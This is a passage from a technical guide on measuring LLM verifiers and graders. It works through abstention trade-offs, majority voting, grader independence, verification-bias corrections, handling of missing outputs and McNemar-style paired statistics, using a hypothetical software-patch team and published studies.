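*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two systems that can decline to answer. The first answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the second answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first therefore gives wrong answers to 0.05% of all questions and correct answers to 4.95%, compared with 8% and 72% for the second. These figures don't show which system is better at deciding which answers to withhold. If the second system answered only its most confident 5%, it might also get 99% of them right.

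If only one of two systems has an adjustable threshold, the experimenter can adjust it until the coverages match. Suppose a rival to the team's verifier releases 102 patches, 96 of them correct, for a precision of 94.1%. The team's verifier currently has a precision of 91.3%, but at a threshold of 0.7 it also releases 102 patches, and its precision is 96.1%.

At equal coverage, one system can have a lower risk than another only because its drafts are better or because it withholds more of the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues separate the two with an exact formula. Let c be the coverage and r₀ the share of wrong answers before any change to the system. Then

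risk = r₀/c − A − ((1 − c)/c)D.

A is the net number of wrong answers that the new system turns into right ones, divided by the number of answers it releases. D is the share of withheld cases in which the original answer was wrong. In the team's frozen-draft replay, the drafts don't change, so A = 0. With c = 0.69, r₀ = 0.3 and D = 48/62, the formula again gives a risk of 8.7%.

In an end-to-end rerun, A can be large. TruthRL trains a model both to answer questions and to abstain. Zhang and colleagues compared it with the untrained model plus an external measure of confidence, in nine combinations of models and question sets. When the external measure was the average probability of the answer's tokens, 59% of the withheld answers were wrong. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, raised this to 84.6%, about the same as TruthRL's 84.3%.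 TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, which lowered its risk by an average of 5.1 percentage points and made it look better at abstaining than it was.

This suggests another arm for the software team, in which they withhold the 62 patches the generator is least confident about. The removal arm releases every patch, so it can't match the full arm's coverage, and withholding patches at random would leave precision at 70%. If withholding the least confident patches raises precision to 88%, most of the verifier's gain was available without a verifier.

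### Asking the verifier more than once

Since verdicts vary, a team may want to ask the verifier several times and follow the majority. This reduces errors on drafts that most calls judge correctly, but increases them on drafts that most calls get wrong. If each call has a 40% chance of accepting a particular wrong draft, a majority of nine independent calls will accept it 27% of the time. If the chance is 60%, the majority will accept it 73% of the time.

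The verifier multiplies the odds that a released draft is correct by t/f. If k calls have the acceptance rates tₖ and fₖ, a majority vote lowers precision when

fₖ/f₁ > tₖ/t₁,

that is, when it raises false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. A rise in f alone is not enough, because t may rise faster.

Iyengar tested this on answers that eight language models had judged, treating each call as the verdict of one of the eight, chosen at random. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, going from one call to nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 0.507 to 0.534, a factor of 1.052. The share of correct answers accepted rose from 0.931 to 0.955, a factor of 1.026. For a generator with p = 0.7, making nine times as many calls would change the results very little. Precision would fall from 81.1% to 80.7%, and correct yield with one draft would rise from 65.2% to 66.9%.

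These totals mix easy and hard problems, so Iyengar also applied the condition to each problem separately. Nine calls lowered the precision ceiling on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling stayed almost the same, at about 72%. This is probably because the models share mistakes. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models. On GPQA's science questions, by contrast, nine calls cut false acceptances by a quarter and raised true acceptances by 7%. With 64 drafts per question, the system solved 4.8 percentage points more of the questions. The only safe way to learn which pattern applies is to measure t and f with one call and with several.

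Hu and colleagues simulated five calls, each wrong about 35% of the time, and varied how often the calls shared errors. When the errors were independent, a majority vote raised accuracy, averaged over right and wrong items, from 64% to 75%. The gain shrank steadily as the errors became more alike and disappeared when all five calls made the same mistakes.

Agreement among calls can also serve as a score. In another of the study's simulations with independent errors, a simple majority was right on 78% of items. When four of five votes had to agree, the system decided 49% of items and was right on 89% of those. When all five had to agree, it decided 13% and was right on 97% of those. Shared errors make this method less reliable because the calls then agree even when they are wrong. With real verifiers whose errors were fairly independent, the system decided 59% of items and was right on 92%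 of those. With verifiers that shared a source of error, it decided 90% but was right on only 75% of those, so choosing verifiers by coverage alone would have favored the worse ones.

### Prompts and tools

The wording of the verifier's prompt is effectively part of the acceptance rule, because it can change the verdict on the same draft. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated Jin and Chen's experiment with six newer models. Each model reviewed the same short Python and Java programs under several prompts. The models rejected 10.6% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict, 14.0% when they also had to explain it, and 16.0% when they had to explain it and propose a fix. False acceptances hardly changed, at 1.0% with the shortest prompt and 0.8% with the longest.

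For the software team, an increase of 5.4 percentage points in false rejections would mean withholding about eight more of its 140 correct patches. But some of the rejections in the experiment were justified. Further checks found real defects in 79 programs that the benchmark had labelled correct. With corrected labels, false rejections rose only from 3.7% to 5.9%. The rise was also much smaller than the original experiment's average of 18.8 points, although the models, settings and scoring all differed.

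Farrag found an increase of 5.6 points when missing verdicts counted as rejections and 5.4 when they counted as acceptances. A strict program for reading verdicts disagreed with the original, looser one on only 28 of 30,597 replies. Some of these began with "NO." and continued on the same line, which the strict program couldn't classify. Either rule was safe here because so few replies were unclear, but a team has to count its own unclear replies before it can assume the same.

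The longer prompt is more useful in a system that uses the criticism. When the models correctly rejected a buggy program, 93.1% of their fixes passed the task's tests. The fixes can also help catch false rejections. Jin and Chen's filter runs the original program and the proposed fix on the same inputs and reverses the rejection if the two behave identically or if only the fix fails. In Farrag's experiment, the filter reduced false rejections of Python programs from 12.5% to 8.6%, while false acceptances rose from 0.8% to 1.2%.

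Tools do not necessarily make a verifier more accurate. Showing the reviewers what each program returned on the examples in its task lowered false rejections by 1.5 points, but with corrected labels the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. A coding agent with permission to run programs rejected 18.2% of correct programs, compared with an average of 8.8% for the six reviewers on the same benchmark. The agent used a different model, so tool access may not be the cause of the higher rate. According to its logs, the agent used commands in 171 of 300 reviews. In 168 of those, it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix, and it ran the program as given once.

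Kim and colleagues found larger shifts when models checked references. Changing only the prompt's wording moved a model's false rejection rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, although the ranking of the models stayed much the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 12.7% of valid references when it worked from memory and 43.1% when it could search with bibtex-updater. The models tended to reject a reference as soon as one search found no match, even though real papers are often missing from some databases.

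The researchers then applied fixed rules to search results from three databases. Rejecting a reference if any database lacked it caught 83.5% of the bad references but also rejected 72.9% of the valid ones. Rejecting it only if all three lacked it caught 25.1% of the bad references and rejected 4.9% of the valid ones. A fourth database had refused every request that used the researchers' access key. A verifier that treats such a refusal as "no record found" will reject valid references whenever the service is down, so the acceptance rule needs to handle failed searches separately.

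### When few drafts are wrong

The share of rejections that are justified depends on how many drafts are wrong in the first place. It equals

(1 − f)(1 − p) / ((1 − f)(1 − p) + (1 − t)p).

For the software team, this is 48/62, or 77%. With the better generator described earlier and the same t and f, it would drop to 8/27, or 30%, so most of the rejected patches would be fine.

References are an extreme case, because nearly all of them are valid. In *HALLMARK*, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 90.6% of bad references and 15.4% of valid ones, while GPT-5.1 rejected 83.7% of bad references and 41.1% of valid ones. The table shows what percentage of each model's rejections would be correct, depending on how many of the references are bad.

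| Bad references | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10.7% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 23.6% | 9.7% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 18.5% |
| 30% | 71.6% | 46.6% |

In the benchmark's main set, 54% of the references are bad, and about 87% of Opus 4.7's rejections are justified. Kim and colleagues consider 2% bad references realistic for a conference. With so few bad references, a smaller share of the rejections would be justified, so an evaluator who reported only the 87% figure would badly mislead conference organisers about how many authors they would wrongly accuse.

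If 2% of references are bad, accepting only those that pass Opus 4.7's check would raise precision from 98% to 99.8%. But the check would withhold more than eight valid references for each bad one. It would be worthwhile only if a bad reference did over eight times as much harm as a valid one did good. When Opus 4.7 gave no verdict on the 10% of references it was least sure about, its false rejection rate fell from 15.4% to 9.8%. The same step barely changed DeepSeek-V3.2's rate, from 70.2% to 69.9%, because its confidence was a poor indicator of whether it was right.

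## Grading outputs and counting the missing ones

The examples so far assumed we know which patches are correct. In an ablation, a grader makes that judgment. The grader can be a person, a model or a test suite, and it scores outputs for the evaluation without affecting what the system releases. Graders also make mistakes, which are most misleading when the verifier makes the same ones.

### Why the grader must be independent of the verifier

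Suppose the software team replays its 200 stored patches and tries three graders. The first is never wrong. The second uses the verifier's model and prompt and gives the same verdicts as the verifier, passing 90% of correct patches and 20% of wrong ones. The third has the same pass rates as the second, but its mistakes are unrelated to the verifier's.

| Grader | Precision without verifier | Precision with verifier | Apparent gain in precision | Apparent change in correct yield |
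|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 70.0% | 91.3% | +21.3 points | −7.0 points |
| Repeats the verifier's verdicts | 69.0% | 100% | +31.0 points | 0 |
| Equally accurate, unrelated mistakes | 69.0% | 83.9% | +14.9 points | −11.1 points |

The second grader approves all 138 released patches, including the 12 wrong ones, because the verifier has already approved them. It also fails the 14 correct patches that the verifier withheld, so the verifier seems not to have withheld any correct patches. The third grader understates the verifier's gain in precision, shrinking it to 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 of its true size. Both imperfect graders score the removal arm at 69%, so the team couldn't tell from that arm alone which kind of grader it has.

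A grader can make the same mistakes as the verifier if they share a model, a prompt or a set of tests. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) warns that the overlap may be accidental, for instance when two components use similar prompts. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) measures the effect on programming problems by letting a model pick the best of 16 programs and comparing its scores with fixed unit tests. The scores were inflated by 0.588 when Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs and by 0.378 when the larger Qwen3-8B judged the same ones. Reusing test cases has a similar effect. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) found that systems that repeatedly keep their best-scoring version overestimate their own progress. Its remedy is a small audit set that the system never uses for selection. Scoring the first and last versions on a 64-item audit set took a tenth as many evaluations as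 the search.

Choosing a grader from another company reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models used as graders overrated models weaker than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. The effect was strongest among models from the same company, but it also appeared across companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models carried only as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their mistakes were independent.

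A second grader can expose a bad one, but it can't certify a good one. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five models compare 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which users had already voted. Among 23 pairs of chatbots with a clear human preference, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each matched the users on 22. They were wrong about the same pair, so requiring them to agree added nothing. GPT-6 Luna reached a firm conclusion on 14 pairs and matched the users on only seven. Requiring it to agree with Haiku removed most of its errors, but left a conclusion for only eight pairs. Without the users' votes, nobody could have told these two situations apart. (The votes record preferences, so a grader that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong.)

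The choice of grader can change the gap between two systems as well as their scores. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, regraded the same runs of two web agents on the WebVoyager benchmark. The benchmark's own grader gave the agents success rates of 90.6% and 74.6%. A stricter grader, which agreed much better with human labels in separate tests, gave them 71.0% and 37.9%, widening the gap from 16 to 33 points.

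For the software team, the best grader is probably an engineer with a set of tests that neither the generator nor the verifier has seen.

### Blind grading

An engineer who knows that a patch passed the verifier may read it less critically. The team can prevent this in four steps:

1. Put the outputs of both arms into one pile, together with the drafts that the verifier rejected.
2. Remove the arm's name, the verdict, the verifier's comments, the attempt number and anything else that gives the source away.
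3. Shuffle the pile and give each item a random code.
4. Lock the grades before matching the codes to the arms.

Including the rejected drafts matters even if the team only wants to know precision. Without them, every patch in the full arm's pile has passed a check, and an engineer who realizes this may grade less carefully.

Rosset and colleagues had annotators judge 106 recorded attempts at web tasks, first without help and then after seeing the automatic verifier's verdict and scores. The annotators changed 16.6% of their judgements about success, nearly always from success to failure. Their agreement with the verifier, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), rose from 0.39 to 0.63. Many of these changes were probably right, since the verifier pointed out failures that the annotators had missed. But an evaluation that uses only the second set of labels can't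 distinguish an accurate verifier from a persuasive one. The blind grades should therefore be the main result, and a second look should cover cases where the grader and verifier agreed as well as those where they didn't.

Blinding a grader doesn't make it independent of the models it grades. In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, Xu and Chen (2026) ran a small pilot in which Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewed each other's answers. A fresh copy of Claude Opus 5 then decided whether each review had found a problem that mattered. It received shuffled packets without model names or the study's hypothesis, and had to check factual claims against the source code. But every packet contained either an answer or a review by a Claude model. The grader found an important problem in two of ten reviews by Claude and six of ten by Codex. Xu and Chen point out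 that a preference for Claude's writing would have pushed the numbers the other way. That is some reassurance, but with so few reviews and different tasks in each direction, it can't rule out bias.

As another safeguard, the team could record a result that needs no judgement, such as the number of released patches reverted within a month. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) recommends keeping such a result beside any model's scores.

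### Grading the rejected drafts

If the engineers graded only what the system releases, as teams are often tempted to do, they would see 126 correct patches and 12 wrong ones and calculate precision correctly as 91.3%. But t and f would both come out at 100%, because the verifier accepted every patch they graded. They also wouldn't know that the removal arm would have released another 14 correct patches.

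In medicine, the same problem is called verification bias. "Verification" here means the definitive test, which corresponds to the team's grader, not its verifier. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives* gives the example of PSA, a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose PSA level is above a threshold, so nobody knows how many men below it have cancer. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 that found unrecognized verification bias in 26% of them.

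Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983. It takes the proportions among the patients who did get the definitive test and applies them to untested patients with the same screening result. For the software team, this means grading all 138 accepted patches and a random 31 of the 62 rejected ones. Each graded rejection stands for two, so it gets a weight of 2. If seven of the 31 turn out to be correct and 24 wrong, the estimates are

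t = 126 / (126 + 2 × 7) = 90%,

f = 12 / (12 + 2 × 24) = 20%.

Without the weights, the same grades would give t = 126/133, or 94.7%, and f = 12/36, or 33.3%.

Grading only a random half of the 62 rejected patches adds some uncertainty. With 14 correct patches among the 62, the half will usually contain between four and ten of them. The estimate of t would then fall between 86% and 94%, and the estimate of f between 18% and 22%. The method is weakest when the verifier rarely rejects correct work. If only two of the 62 were correct, a random half would contain neither about a quarter of the time, leading to an estimate that the verifier never rejects a correct patch.

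The correction also assumes that, among patches with the same verdict, whether a patch is graded doesn't depend on whether it is correct. Doctors can seldom guarantee this, because they order more tests for patients who worry them, but the team can by drawing the sample at random. If engineers instead pick the rejected patches that look promising, the weights will exaggerate the number of false rejections.

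Another mistake is to use a better grader for one group than for the other, such as engineers for accepted patches and a model for rejected ones. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls this differential verification and warns that it can make both false positives and false negatives look rarer than they are. It cites a lung scan study in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 had the standard follow-up test, and the researchers classified the other 74 by a different criterion.

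### Correcting a model grader's mistakes

The team can grade 200 patches by hand, but not 20,000. With that many, it may have to use a model as the grader and estimate the model's error rates from a smaller hand-graded set. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula from medical screening. If the grader passes a share a of correct outputs and a share b of wrong ones, then

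true share correct = (share passed − b) / (a − b).

Suppose a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, and the proportions of the 200-patch example hold. The grader passes 72.0% of the drafts in the removal arm and 84.8% of the released drafts in the full arm, an apparent gain of 12.8 points. The formula corrects these figures to the true values, 70.0% and 91.3%.

Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when the calibration set has a different share of correct outputs than the test set, as long as a and b stay the same. They may change in a verifier ablation, because the wrong patches that get past the verifier are probably the hardest to spot, so a model grader may miss them more often too. If the grader passes 30% of wrong drafts overall but 75% of those the verifier accepts, it passes 88.7% of the full arm's patches. Correcting this figure with the overall b gives a precision of 97.8% and an apparent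 gain of 27.8 points, when the true gain is 21.3. Using a separate b for the full arm gives the right answer, but the formula then divides by 0.15, so an error of one point in the share passed shifts the result by almost seven points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which a shared correction made a comparison between two models less accurate. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on biology questions, but the raw verdicts of the grader, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind because the grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers. Correcting both models with one shared calibration widened this false deficit to 33.0 points, with a confidence interval far from zero. A different method that calibrated each model separately correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends reporting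 a − b for each system, and the difference between the two values, before trusting any corrected comparison.

That second method is prediction-powered inference, which corrects the result directly without estimating a and b. In its simplest form, the team takes a random sample of cases, has engineers grade both arms' outputs on them, and computes

corrected difference = model's difference on all cases + (engineers' difference − model's difference) on the sample.

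If the model's grades show a gain in correct yield of 8 points overall, but on the sample they show 10 points where the engineers' grades show 14, the corrected gain is 12 points, because the 4-point difference is added to the overall figure. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) extends the method to several common statistical tests and gives rules for using it. The engineers must grade the same cases in every arm, and at least 30 of them. Nobody may use those cases to improve the model's grading prompt, because the model would then look more accurate than it is.

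The correction is needed even when the model agrees closely with people. Arawjo shows this with 860 student essays on four topics. Trained raters had found no significant difference in quality between the topics (p = 0.47). A panel of six models agreed with human scores well enough for most journals, with a weighted kappa of 0.66, but its raw scores showed a highly significant difference (p = 0.00019). The panel had overrated essays on one topic and underrated those on another. After correction with 30 human-graded essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

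These methods need human grades, and *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) explains why more model verdicts can't replace them. If a grader prefers longer answers, its comparisons look the same as they would if longer answers were better. A few trusted labels can show which is true.

The model may not be worth using if engineers are grading anyway. Lee and colleagues tested seven model graders on chatbot comparisons and found that direct grading with the same human effort gave a more precise answer than any of them. By Arawjo's formula, if the squared correlation between the model's scores and the engineers' is 0.4, hand-grading 50 of 1,000 cases and using the model's scores gives about the same precision as hand-grading 81 cases without the model. If the correlation is much weaker, the gain hardly justifies using the model.

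### When one arm produces no output

Grades can only cover outputs that exist. In the deep-research ablation described earlier, only 68 of 100 tasks ended with a report after the researchers removed the verifier. *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* gives a citation accuracy of 30.29% for those 68 reports and 87.53% for the full system. The two percentages seem to cover different sets of tasks, because the 87.53% also appears in the main comparison with other systems on DeepResearch Bench, which has 100 tasks, and the paper gives no separate score for the full system on the 68.

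The main finding still holds despite this problem, assuming that the full system finished all 100 tasks and that accuracy is averaged over reports. Even if the full system scored 100% on the 32 tasks that the version without the verifier failed, it must have averaged at least 81.7% on the other 68 to reach 87.53% overall. Its lead on those shared tasks was therefore at least 51 points. The number of valid citations per task depends on how the failures are counted. It was 9.64 for the full system and 4.75 without the verifier, but counting the 32 failures as zero lowers the second figure to 3.23.

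The choice of analysis matters more when the difference is smaller. Suppose the software team runs both arms from scratch on its 200 bug reports, with a verifier that sends back criticism, and every missing patch is due to a crash:

| Which arm delivered a patch | Reports | Correct, full arm | Correct, removal arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 145 | 120 | 112 |
| Full arm only | 45 | 30 | – |
| Removal arm only | 5 | – | 3 |
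| Neither | 5 | – | – |

The same results support very different conclusions:

| Analysis | Full arm | Removal arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each arm on its own completed reports | 78.9% | 76.7% | +2.3 points |
| Reports completed in both arms | 82.8% | 77.2% | +5.5 points |
| All reports, missing patches count as failures | 75.0% | 57.5% | +17.5 points |
| Worst case for the verifier | 75.0% | 82.5% | −7.5 points |
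| Best case for the verifier | 80.0% | 57.5% | +22.5 points |

The first row has the same problem as the deep-research comparison, because each arm has its own set of reports. The second row uses the same 145 reports for both arms, but includes only reports for which both arms produced a patch. Those reports are probably easier than average, and the comparison leaves out the verifier's effect on whether an arm produces a patch at all. It is useful as a secondary result about patch quality when both systems work.

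The main analysis should normally count missing patches as failures, because most users care whether the bug gets fixed, and a crash doesn't fix it. This is wrong only when the failure had nothing to do with the system, such as a power cut during a run or a file lost before grading. The outcome is then unknown, and the best remedy is to rerun the case in both arms.

If a rerun is impossible, the team can calculate bounds. For the worst case, it counts every missing patch in the full arm as wrong and every missing patch in the removal arm as correct. For the best case, it does the reverse. These bounds need no assumptions about the missing patches, but here they are too wide to be useful. Knowing why each run stopped makes them much narrower. If a server outage caused only ten of the removal arm's 50 missing patches and four of the full arm's ten, the other crashes are real failures, and the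 difference must lie between +12.5 and +19.5 points.

In Xu and Chen's pilot, only 20 of 23 attempts produced both a complete answer and a completed review. Eight of those 20 reviews (40%) found an important problem. Depending on what the other three would have shown, the share for all 23 attempts lies between 35% and 48%, which shows how a few missing cases can matter in a small study. Xu and Chen also argue against recording a missing review as one that found nothing, because that would make skipping reviews look safer.

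Their software could also count a review as complete when the reviewer had received only 1% of its input, or when the reviewer's process had ended with an error after writing a verdict. The researchers discovered the second fault after starting a larger study. They hadn't saved the exit status of each attempt, so they couldn't tell which observations it had affected. They set aside 27 records and started again from zero. A team should therefore log how much input each attempt received, how its process ended and whether it produced a usable output.

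### What a crash reveals

A crash after removing the verifier shows that some later part of the system depends on something the verifier provided. In the deep-research system, the verifier combines fixed rules with a language model's judgement. The rules check the format of the plan and the tool calls, and the system sends a faulty plan back for revision. The 14 failures during planning are therefore good evidence that the system depends on its format checks, but not that the language model distinguishes good plans from bad ones.

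The large difference in citation accuracy is also hard to attribute. One of the verifier's rules requires every web address in the research results to match a page the system retrieved, and a few lines of code could enforce it. The full system also made 12.82 searches per task, compared with 5.13 without the verifier, so some of the improvement may come from having more sources. The verifier and the model that replaced the benchmark's graders both belong to the Qwen family. The researchers asked people to compare reports, but those comparisons covered images and presentation and did not include the version without the verifier.

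A removal arm that kept all the fixed rules, including the one on web addresses, would separate these explanations better. To test the model's judgement, the researchers could collect plans that pass the format checks, have people grade them without seeing the verdicts, and count how many good plans and how many bad plans the model accepts.

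## Statistics for paired comparisons

Grading both arms gives two results for every case. Some results would change in a rerun even if the verifier did nothing, so the team has to work out how large a difference between the arms chance alone could produce. Because both arms ran on the same cases, this depends on how often their results disagree.

### Fixes and regressions

In the code-review experiment by Xiang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote one program for each of 116 medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other model's, which gave six conditions, two without review and four with it. The reviewer made a single pass and could not run the program. Hidden tests graded the drafts and the final programs. The results for GPT-5.5's drafts, before and after Claude reviewed them, were:

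| | Passed after review | Failed after review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft passed | 78 | 5 | 83 |
| Draft failed | 26 | 7 | 33 |
| Total | 104 | 12 | 116 |

The pass rate rose from 71.6% to 89.7%. The 78 problems that passed in both arms cancel out in the subtraction, so the gain comes entirely from the 31 discordant pairs, the problems on which the two arms had different outcomes. These were 26 fixes and five regressions, which give a gain of (26 − 5)/116, or 18.1 percentage points.

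If review made no difference on average, a discordant pair would be as likely to be a regression as a fix, like a coin toss. The other 85 problems give no information about which arm is better. They matter only for the size of the effect, since 21 extra passes are a larger gain among 116 problems than among 1,000. The statistician Quinn McNemar based a test on this idea in 1947. Its exact version gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if fixes and regressions were equally likely:

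p = 2 × P(at most 5 heads in 31 tosses) = 2 × 206,368 / 2³¹ = 0.00019.

Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gain. To see how large the gain might be, the team also needs an interval. For g fixes and h regressions among N cases, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(g + h − (g − h)²/N) / N = √(31 − 21²/116) / 116 = 0.045.

Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of 9.3 to 26.9 points. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, found that this simple method performs poorly and that its limits can fall outside the possible range. *Confidence intervals for Paired Proportions in SAS* describes several better methods. The easiest, by Bonett and Price, adds one to g, one to h and two to N before the calculation. It gives 8.8 to 26.8 points, so the choice of method hardly matters here, but it can when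 there are few discordant pairs.

If the two pass rates had come from different problems, the margin of error would have been 9.9 points instead of about 9. Pairing helps only a little here because the arms disagreed on more than a quarter of the problems. Pairing helps much more when the arms usually agree. For example, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, consider two versions of a model that are each right about half the time and disagree on 10% of questions. Ignoring the pairing in that example would make the standard error about 2.2 times too large.

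The exact test is also cautious. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) examined 9,595 scenarios with no true difference. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the exact test gave a false alarm 2.0% of the time on average. They prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact test's p-value. Its false alarm rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. In one of their examples, an airway condition appeared in seven children after a stem cell transplant and disappeared in one. The exact test gives p = 0.070 and the mid-p version gives p = 0.039, so a team should choose its version before it sees the results.

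### When review made the programs worse

The next table shows all four pairs of writer and reviewer. The intervals use Bonett and Price's adjustment, and the values in the last column are corrected for the number of comparisons.

| Writer → reviewer | Draft | After review | Fixes | Regressions | Change in points (95% interval) | Exact p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 → Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | +18.1 (8.8 to 26.8) | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
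| GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | +12.9 (4.1 to 21.4) | 0.006 | 0.022 |
| Claude → Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | 0 (−4.7 to 4.7) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude → GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | −8.6 (−15.4 to −1.6) | 0.021 | 0.046 |

GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's working programs and repaired only three failing ones. In one of the cases that Xiang and colleagues read, it replaced a correct method for finding a running median with one that failed the tests. The reviewer always had to output a complete program, which may have encouraged such rewrites. Claude's review of its own work left the pass rate unchanged, but the interval is wide enough to allow a gain or loss of four points.

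For one problem, Claude's fix required no judgement. Claude only removed formatting marks around GPT-5.5's program that had prevented the grading software from reading it, and a format check could have done the same.

Xiang and colleagues compared the final programs of the two mixed pairs and did not claim a difference in pass rates. GPT-5.5's drafts with Claude's review passed on 13 problems where the reverse order failed, and failed on five where it passed (p = 0.096). But the effects of review for the two writers, +18.1 and −8.6 points, differ by 26.7 points. Even if the errors in the two estimates combined in the worst possible way, the 95% interval for that difference would run from about 11 to 42 points. The effect of review therefore does differ between the two writers for these models, though part of the difference may arise because GPT-5.5's drafts left more to fix.

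A significant gain also doesn't make the pair the best choice. Claude alone solved 106 problems at $0.23 each, while GPT-5.5 with Claude's review solved 104 at $0.44 each.

The experiment includes only problems for which all six conditions produced a valid program within four attempts. A timeout in one condition therefore removes the problem from every comparison, including those that don't involve that condition. If review caused more timeouts, the pass rates would not reflect it.

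### Correcting for several comparisons

Six conditions make 15 possible pairs. Even if no pair truly differed, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag almost one of them on average. Xiang and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results called significant. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its rank. If a larger p-value ends up with a smaller corrected value, the smaller p-value takes that value too. GPT-5.5's harmful review ranked seventh, so its corrected p-value is 0.0213 × 15/7, or 0.046.

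Holm's method is stricter because it limits the chance of even one false positive. If it were applied to all 15 tests, the effect of GPT-5.5's review on its own drafts and the harm from its review of Claude's drafts would no longer be significant. But only four of the 15 pairs compare a draft with its reviewed version. If the researchers had named those four as their main comparisons beforehand, Holm's method would have multiplied the three smallest p-values by 4, 3 and 2, and all three would have stayed below 0.05. A team with one verifier and several comparison arms can gain a lot of statistical power by choosing its main comparisons in advance.

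### A filter can only lose this test

McNemar's test is fair to a reviewer that rewrites programs, because such a reviewer can produce both fixes and regressions. A pure filter can't produce fixes. In the software team's frozen-draft replay, the verifier withheld 14 correct patches and 48 wrong ones. If a withheld patch counts as a failure, the paired table is:

| | Full arm correct | Full arm failed |
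|---|---|---|
| Removal arm correct | 126 | 14 |
| Removal arm wrong | 0 | 60 |

The 14 regressions and zero fixes give p = 0.0001, but this is weaker evidence against the verifier than it appears, because withholding a patch can cause a regression but never a fix. Any filter that withholds six correct patches does significantly worse at the 0.05 level, even if it also stops every wrong patch. The 48 wrong patches that the verifier stopped count as failures in both arms, so they don't affect the test.

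The remedy is to keep withheld outputs separate:

| Draft released by the removal arm | Full arm released it correct | Full arm released it wrong | Full arm withheld it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 126 | 0 | 14 | 140 |
| Wrong | 0 | 12 | 48 | 60 |

If the verifier can also rewrite patches or trigger new attempts, the two zeros can become positive. If the removal arm can also withhold patches, the table needs a third row. Crashes should have their own category. In medicine, *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* similarly distinguishes a test with no recorded result from one with an uninterpretable result.

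*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* likewise recommends a separate category for scans with unclear results, and advises counting each one as an error when calculating accuracy, whether or not the patient has the disease. Otherwise, a test could look accurate because patients who were hard to diagnose were left out of the calculation. This rule would be wrong for a filter, whose purpose is to withhold some outputs.

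From the table, the team can calculate separate intervals for the verifier's benefit and its cost. These use Wilson's method, a standard interval for a single proportion:

| Result | Count | Share of all 200 reports | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches stopped | 48 | 24% | 18.6% to 30.4% |
| Correct patches lost | 14 | 7% | 4.2% to 11.4% |

Dividing instead by the 60 wrong patches and the 140 correct ones gives the verifier's error rates. The interval is 12% to 32% for f and 84% to 94% for t. The interval for f is wider because there were fewer wrong patches than correct ones.

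A single test makes sense only after the team has decided how much a wrong patch matters. If a wrong patch does as much harm as a correct one does good, the team can compare 48 with 14 as if they were fixes and regressions, and the result strongly favors the verifier (p < 0.0001).

### Intervals for precision

The verifier raised precision from 70% to 91.3%, but the two figures have different denominators, 200 patches and 138. The bootstrap handles such ratios without a special formula:

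1. Draw 200 bug reports at random from the original 200, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep both arms' results for each report drawn.
3. Calculate precision in each arm and subtract.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

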